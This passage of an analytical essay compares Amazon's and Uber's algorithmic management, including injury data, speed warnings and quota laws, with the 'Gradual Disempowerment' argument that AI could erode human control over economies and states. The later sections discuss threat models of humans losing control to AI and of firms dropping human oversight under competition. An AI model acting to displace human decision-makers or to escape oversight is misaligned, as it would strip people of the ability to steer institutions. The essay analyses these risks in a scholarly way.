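The comparison with Burawoy is useful but strained. His coworkers could earn extra money, and one told him that nobody pushed people around. Amazon pays no bonus for exceeding the rate, according to the Senate HELP Committee, and a worker who falls behind may get a warning. Cheon and Erickson count tricks such as scanning a printed barcode as consent because workers are free not to use them. That is a weak test of consent, and using a trick to avoid a warning looks more like self-protection.

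Workers also mostly use these tricks on their own. Cheon and Erickson found little collective resistance and suggest that individual scoring and Amazon's opposition to unions may both contribute to this. The assembly line Edwards described brought workers together, but Amazon's workers are often isolated at their stations and learn about the system more from online forums than from each other.

### Whether the pace causes injury

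In Gutelius and Pinto's survey, 41% of workers reported an injury on the job at Amazon. In the previous month, 69% had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the work, and 34% had done so at least three times. Among workers who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53% reported an injury, compared with 26% of those who never felt it. The figures for burnout were 78% and 15%.

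These are correlations from a single survey. Pressure may lead to injuries, but an injured worker may also struggle to keep up and feel more pressure as a result. When the researchers asked injured workers what had contributed to their injuries, 46% chose pace or workload, about as many as chose heavy packages or awkward lifting.

The survey's injury figures are also far above the official ones. Amazon reported 6.7 injuries per 100 workers in 2022. The difference is partly because the survey's 41% covers a person's whole time at the company, but even among those who had been there a year or less, 32% said they had been injured. Official figures include only injuries that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work, whereas the survey let workers decide what counted, and some included bruises and cuts. About a third of injured workers had not reported the injury. Of these,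 53% said it wasn't serious and 25% feared negative consequences. Amazon's on-site first-aid clinics may lower the official count further, since 22% of the injured workers who used one said staff discouraged them from seeing an outside doctor. Gutelius and Pinto doubt that definitions explain most of the gap and suspect Amazon's records miss many injuries. They give less weight to the possibility that injured workers were more likely to take the survey.

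In 2020, Project Soteria's researchers analyzed records for about 423,000 Amazon employees over 28 weeks, testing 42 variables that might explain why injuries had fallen that spring. Injury risk rose with the number of items a worker processed per hour, and at some sites it doubled after a worker's first speed warning. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team recommended keeping speed warnings suspended and giving workers more time off. Amazon's leaders rejected both recommendations, then asked for ways to reduce injuries without hurting productivity.

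The Senate HELP Committee concludes that Amazon knew speed was injuring people and accepted the injuries as part of doing business. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Amazon called the Soteria paper "analytically unsound" and the premise of the Senate report "fundamentally flawed". Two years after the first Soteria reports, the company had a second internal team audit the work. That team suggested that the injuries reflected workers' "frailty" and "intrinsic likelihood of injury", and Amazon told the committee that this analysis was the accurate one.

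"Frailty" is an ordinary statistical term for unmeasured differences in people's risk, though the committee took it as blaming the workers. The objection behind it is serious, because people who are both slower and more prone to injury will collect more warnings and more injuries even if neither causes the other. Soteria's model also produced at least one odd result, that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 with no more injuries if Amazon gave them far more unpaid time off, staffed its warehouses fully and issued many more warnings. The last condition contradicts the study's own finding about warnings. The committee saw only some of the Soteria reports, and Amazon has not released the full analysis, so outsiders can't check either team's work.

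The suspension of speed warnings offers another test, because it applied across Amazon's warehouses regardless of how frail individual workers were. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021) calculated that injuries fell from 9.0 per 100 full-time workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020. The center is a coalition of four labor unions, but it used the records that employers file with the federal safety regulator. At Walmart's warehouses, which went through the same pandemic, the rate fell only from 3.1 to 3.0. Something specific to Amazon probably changed, and injuries dropped steeply in mid-March, according to the company's weekly figures, just as it relaxed its rules.

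Amazon made other changes in the same weeks. From March 6 to May 1 it allowed unlimited unpaid time off, which gave people a chance to rest and may have kept those most at risk of injury at home. It also introduced social distancing in the warehouses and paid leave for workers with COVID-19. Its workforce was also growing very fast. When Amazon restored the speed warnings in October 2020, it applied them to the slowest 3% of workers, and later went back to 5%.

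The committee's figures for later years make the 2020 result harder to interpret. The table includes the average for large warehouses because Amazon prefers to compare itself with them.

| Year | Amazon injuries per 100 workers | Large warehouses | Speed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 | In force |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 | Suspended March to October |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 | In force |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 | In force |
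| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 | In force |

Amazon's injury rate rose in 2021, as the Strategic Organizing Center had feared, but by 2023 it was back to its 2020 level with the warnings in force. If the warnings had been the main cause of the injuries, the rate should have stayed well above that level. Either other improvements offset their effect or, as the committee suspects, Amazon was recording fewer of its injuries. The 2023 rate was still 31% above the average for all warehouses and nearly double the rate at warehouses run by other companies.

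The evidence that fast, repetitive work causes strain injuries is stronger than the evidence that the warnings do. In 2021 another internal Amazon team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury increased. Pickers regularly exceeded that limit, and Amazon decided not to enforce it after testing the effect on customers. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), whose study Gutelius and Pinto cite, found more sprains and strains at Amazon during busy periods such as its Prime Day sale. They also found that warehouses with more robots had fewer traumatic injuries but more injuries of other kinds, which fits a job in which robots bring the shelves to a worker who stands in one place repeating the same few movements.

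### Quota laws

By December 2024 four states had passed laws that require warehouse employers to tell workers about any quota and the penalties for missing it. The Senate HELP Committee recommended a federal version, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which would go further. It would require employers to explain in writing how they set and monitor each quota, and it would ban quotas that keep workers from following safety rules or from walking to and using the bathroom. It would also require the federal safety regulator to write a standard on the hazards that cause strain injuries.

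In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its warehouse quotas, and Amazon responded that it had no fixed quotas. An employer that ranks workers can disclose the rule but cannot say in advance how fast a worker must go to stay out of the bottom 5%, because that depends on how fast everyone else works. A disclosure law would help a worker with a target of 250 items an hour more than one whose job depends on a ranking. The proposed limits on quotas that interfere with safety or bathroom breaks would help both, as long as the legal definition of a quota included rankings.

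## Employer power compared with a loss of human control to AI

The studies of Uber and Amazon describe a conflict among people, in which managers use software to get more out of workers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people in general, including owners and managers, could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. They present this as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which an AI system suddenly seizes control.

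### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting companies, but the researchers think a larger reason is that firms and states depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century. People have money to spend because their work is useful, which gives firms a reason to make what people want.

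AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other work, whereas AI might eventually do almost all cognitive work better or more cheaply than people. Wages would then shrink, so households would have less power to decide what firms produce. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as governments that rely on oil revenue can often ignore theirs. All of this could happen because firms and governments follow their ordinary incentives, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

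In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but make fewer and fewer important decisions. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. Owning shares might not protect anyone. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. This shows that an owning class can lose its place, although the aristocracy lost it to other people rather than to AI.

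"Disempowerment" therefore has two meanings. In labor scholarship, workers lose say over their work to their employer, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account no human has to gain the power that others lose. Many of the main labor studies appeared before Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and that paper's review of earlier work covers economics, history and sociology but not algorithmic management, so readers mostly have to infer the contrast. Two labor lawyers, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), draw a related contrast in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. They complain that public debate revolves around how many jobs AI might eliminate, when the more immediate issue for millions of people is "what happens to the jobs they keep". But they are contrasting control at work with unemployment, not with humanity's loss of influence.

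### Whose goals the software serves

Uber took in more per hour under dynamic pricing while its drivers earned less, and Amazon's leaders rejected Project Soteria's advice on speed warnings. In both cases company leaders got what they wanted from the software, which is good evidence that the employer-power view describes the present.

Employers' control over their management software is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect most AI systems to do what their owners ask. They argue that society can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions. If every delivery company lets software set its prices because its rivals do, each company gets the tool it ordered, but the industry may end up with an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

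A company that wanted to stop using such a system but couldn't would be better evidence for their argument. Amazon's managers, by contrast, could suspend the speed warnings and bring them back when they chose.

Labor scholars are closer to Kulveit and colleagues in how they see the firm. Kulveit and colleagues cite D. Leggett's 2021 argument that corporations already work like machines with a single purpose, and can harm people where the law is weak and shareholders benefit. A firm's pursuit of profit may conflict with what its own managers would want as citizens or parents. Labor scholars could accept this and still point out who receives the profit.

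### What managers understand

*Freedom under algorithms* (2025), a philosophical article from the University of Essex, takes a position between the two. It describes workers as subject to the power of an algorithm instead of a human manager. It holds that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee the consequences of their choices. Machine-learning systems make this difficult because their outputs are hard to predict, and the article argues that they become less predictable as designers make them more adaptable and useful. Workers also can't learn to anticipate software by getting to know it socially, as they could with a human boss.

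The argument explains a real loss for workers, but it doesn't show that the software holds the power. If managers choose a system and can switch it off, much depends on whether they also understand it. If they do, its unpredictability may simply make their own power harder to resist.

In the summer of 2024, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed mid-level managers, who answered for 6,047 firms in six countries. The OECD's brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 28% of managers who use algorithmic management tools were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they couldn't follow the software's logic. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern of this kind.

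On the other hand, 60% of the managers said the tools improved the quality of their decisions. They attributed this to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. Managers who were losing control to software would probably not report more autonomy, although people may feel in charge even while approving whatever a program recommends. The brief does not report how often managers overrule the software, which would be more informative than either answer.

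Mid-level managers are also a poor proxy for the people who run a company. Jarrahi and colleagues observed that software can strengthen management as a whole while weakening the individual manager. A supervisor may be unable to explain a score from a system that head office or an outside supplier understands well. The firm itself would have lost control only if nobody at any level could explain or change the system, and the survey did not test for that. Many of the tools it covered were also simple scheduling or time-recording programs, much simpler than the AI that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

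### Law and bargaining

If employers decide how to use these tools, laws, unions and customs that constrain employers should change the results. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) gives the survey's figures for particular uses, and the OECD's brief gives those for the broader categories. The European figures are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

| Managers reporting that their firm has software to | United States | Four European countries |
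|---|---|---|
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate workers (any tool) | 90% | 79% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations and messages | 55% | 6% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |

Adoption ranged from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, so algorithmic management is almost as common in these countries as in the United States, but American firms use it far more intensively. More than three-quarters of American firms had at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool in the survey, while European firms typically had three to five. A French company with a scheduling program and an American company that scores phone calls and automates warnings both count as adopters.

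This does not fit well with the idea that the technology determines how employers treat workers, because firms in all five countries can buy similar software. The headline of Stan's article attributes the difference to the law. The OECD is more cautious in its brief, which lists regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and talks between employers and workers as possible reasons why firms avoid the more consequential tools. Japan is another reason for caution about the legal explanation, because EU law does not apply there and only 1% of its firms had software for sanctioning workers. However, Japanese firms used fewer tools of every kind.

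The survey can't separate these causes because it compared countries at one moment, and the countries differ in their industries, unions and management habits as well as their laws. Managers may not know about every tool, or may not want to admit to unpopular ones. American managers reported 90% adoption for each of the three main categories, so some may have counted features that their software offers but nobody uses. These problems could distort the results, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 67% and 4%.

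In the brief, the reasons managers gave for not adopting the tools support the employer-power view more directly. Cost was the top reason in every country. Staff resistance came second in the four European countries and Japan, followed by concern for workers, while a lack of skills came second in the United States. Edwards would have expected staff resistance to affect what employers do.

Most firms in the survey said they consulted workers, but TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations mainly involved managers. TUAC also points to evidence from the Nordic countries that the tools do less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions.

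Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested consultation in a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturers. The participants used a simulated management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Consultation led to agreed designs that seemed likely to keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. The result is encouraging, but the setting was favorable because the experiment was a simulation and German workers have works councils to represent them.

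Some U.S. union contracts, such as those at UPS, contain provisions on automated management and surveillance. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, draws on a survey of union members about their experience with these provisions. Most American workers have no union contract, so even very effective provisions would not cover them.

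### Whether employers still need workers

Labor process theorists assume that employers need the work they pay for. An employer that no longer needed workers would have nobody to monitor, so Amazon's tracking of its warehouse staff is a sign that it still depends on them.

Employers' dependence on workers also gives workers power, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers back. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. This could begin well before those alternatives replace many people, because a company that can credibly threaten to automate a job has more leverage in negotiating pay or quotas. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that firms and workers will stop investing in skills that AI may soon make obsolete, which would make workers easier to replace later.

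Both views would be correct during such a transition. Employers would be gaining power over workers, as labor scholars argue, and they would be gaining it because they needed workers less. The views would diverge only later, if employers stopped needing most workers. The struggle over effort would then end, and so would the bargaining that labor scholars rely on to limit employers.

Wages are an unreliable sign of how much control humans have lost to AI. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. A fall in labor's share of national income is also ambiguous, because it could happen if AI replaced workers or if software helped employers pay the same workers less. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether output still depended on the workers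 whose pay had fallen. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

The later stages of their argument depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share. If progress stopped while firms still needed many people, the conflict that labor scholars describe could go on indefinitely. Evidence from workplaces full of people will become steadily less useful for predicting what happens next if progress continues.

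### Competition among employers

Competition is the best reason to think that the two views belong together. Zoe Adams, a labor lawyer at Cambridge, argues in *Algorithmic Management: A Radical Approach* (2024) that scholars have concentrated on working conditions and mostly neglected the structures of capitalism behind management. Firms have to cut costs faster than their competitors, but they depend on the cooperation of workers who may resist. They therefore invest heavily in technology meant to give them control, and algorithmic management is the latest example. Adams also thinks scholars too often treat algorithmic management as an inevitable product of technical progress. That criticism hardly applies to Kellogg and colleagues, who built their framework on Edwards's account of conflict, though they wrote much more about how employers exercise control than about what compels them to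 seek it.

Adams writes for readers who want to replace capitalism, but her account of competition doesn't depend on that aim. Kulveit and colleagues don't share it, and they describe much the same pressure. They expect companies that let AI systems make decisions to outcompete companies that insist on strict human oversight. Adams sees competition driving employers to control the labor they need, while Kulveit and colleagues expect it eventually to drive employers to do without that labor and hand over their own decisions to AI as well. A chief executive could then have great power over staff but very little over the industry's direction.

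The evidence suggests that employers today have considerable choice in how they manage workers, despite competition. Lyft showed its drivers a waiting timer when Uber did not. Other companies ran warehouses with much lower injury rates than Amazon's and evidently stayed in business. European firms operate with little of the software that American firms use to sanction workers. These differences make it harder for an employer to argue that competition left it no choice.

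But the tools in these examples probably give a firm only a modest advantage, and Amazon's leaders were unwilling to give up even that. If AI could run a company much better than its managers could, a firm would give up a far larger advantage by keeping them in charge. The leeway employers have now is therefore weak evidence that they would keep it.

### Remedies

Labor scholars want rules that bind employers and give workers a say. The EU has gone furthest with its Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the directive creates a rebuttable presumption of employment, so a platform has to prove that a worker is not an employee. It also contains the EU's first rules on algorithmic transparency, requires human oversight, and lets workers ask for a review of automated decisions.

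Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, as MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) notes. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch, in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), was still urging them to adopt the necessary laws.

The directive doesn't protect warehouse workers or anyone else in conventional employment. The EU's AI Act does apply there, but many of the tools in the OECD survey contain no AI, so they fall outside the Act. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets.

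Aloisi and De Stefano want the planned Quality Jobs Act to close these gaps. They think it should ban intrusive surveillance, give workers an enforceable right to independent human review, and require employers to assess a system's risks before installing it. They want employers to remain responsible for software rented from a supplier, which would address the concern about accountability that managers raised in the OECD survey. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because hearing about it shortly before installation gives workers no real influence.

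The Commission has not yet published the act. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped to present it in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. On December 3, 2026, Avanti's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* reported that the Commission was still preparing to present it that month. Unions also have other demands. On December 1, 800 workers rallied in Brussels, and the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers (EFBWW) and two other federations said they would judge the act on whether it contained binding rules on subcontracting and labor intermediaries.

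Meanwhile, the Commission has proposed changes to data protection law that could work against these efforts. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used those rights to request their data, and the Oxford study of British drivers' pay relied on such requests.

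Kulveit and colleagues also favor mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, so a right to human review of a dismissal could serve both purposes. Their other proposals go well beyond the workplace and include taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidize human work in key sectors, restricting what AI systems may own, and building faster and more representative democratic processes. They are not confident in any of these proposals. They write that limits on AI would probably be stopgaps because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them could fall behind countries that did not.

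A tax on AI could support people whom no employer wants to hire, which neither a quota law nor a union contract can do. It would also make them dependent on the state at a time when, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the state would need them less. Bargaining rights avoid that dependence, but they are most useful while employers still need workers, so even someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is the greater danger has a reason to secure them early.
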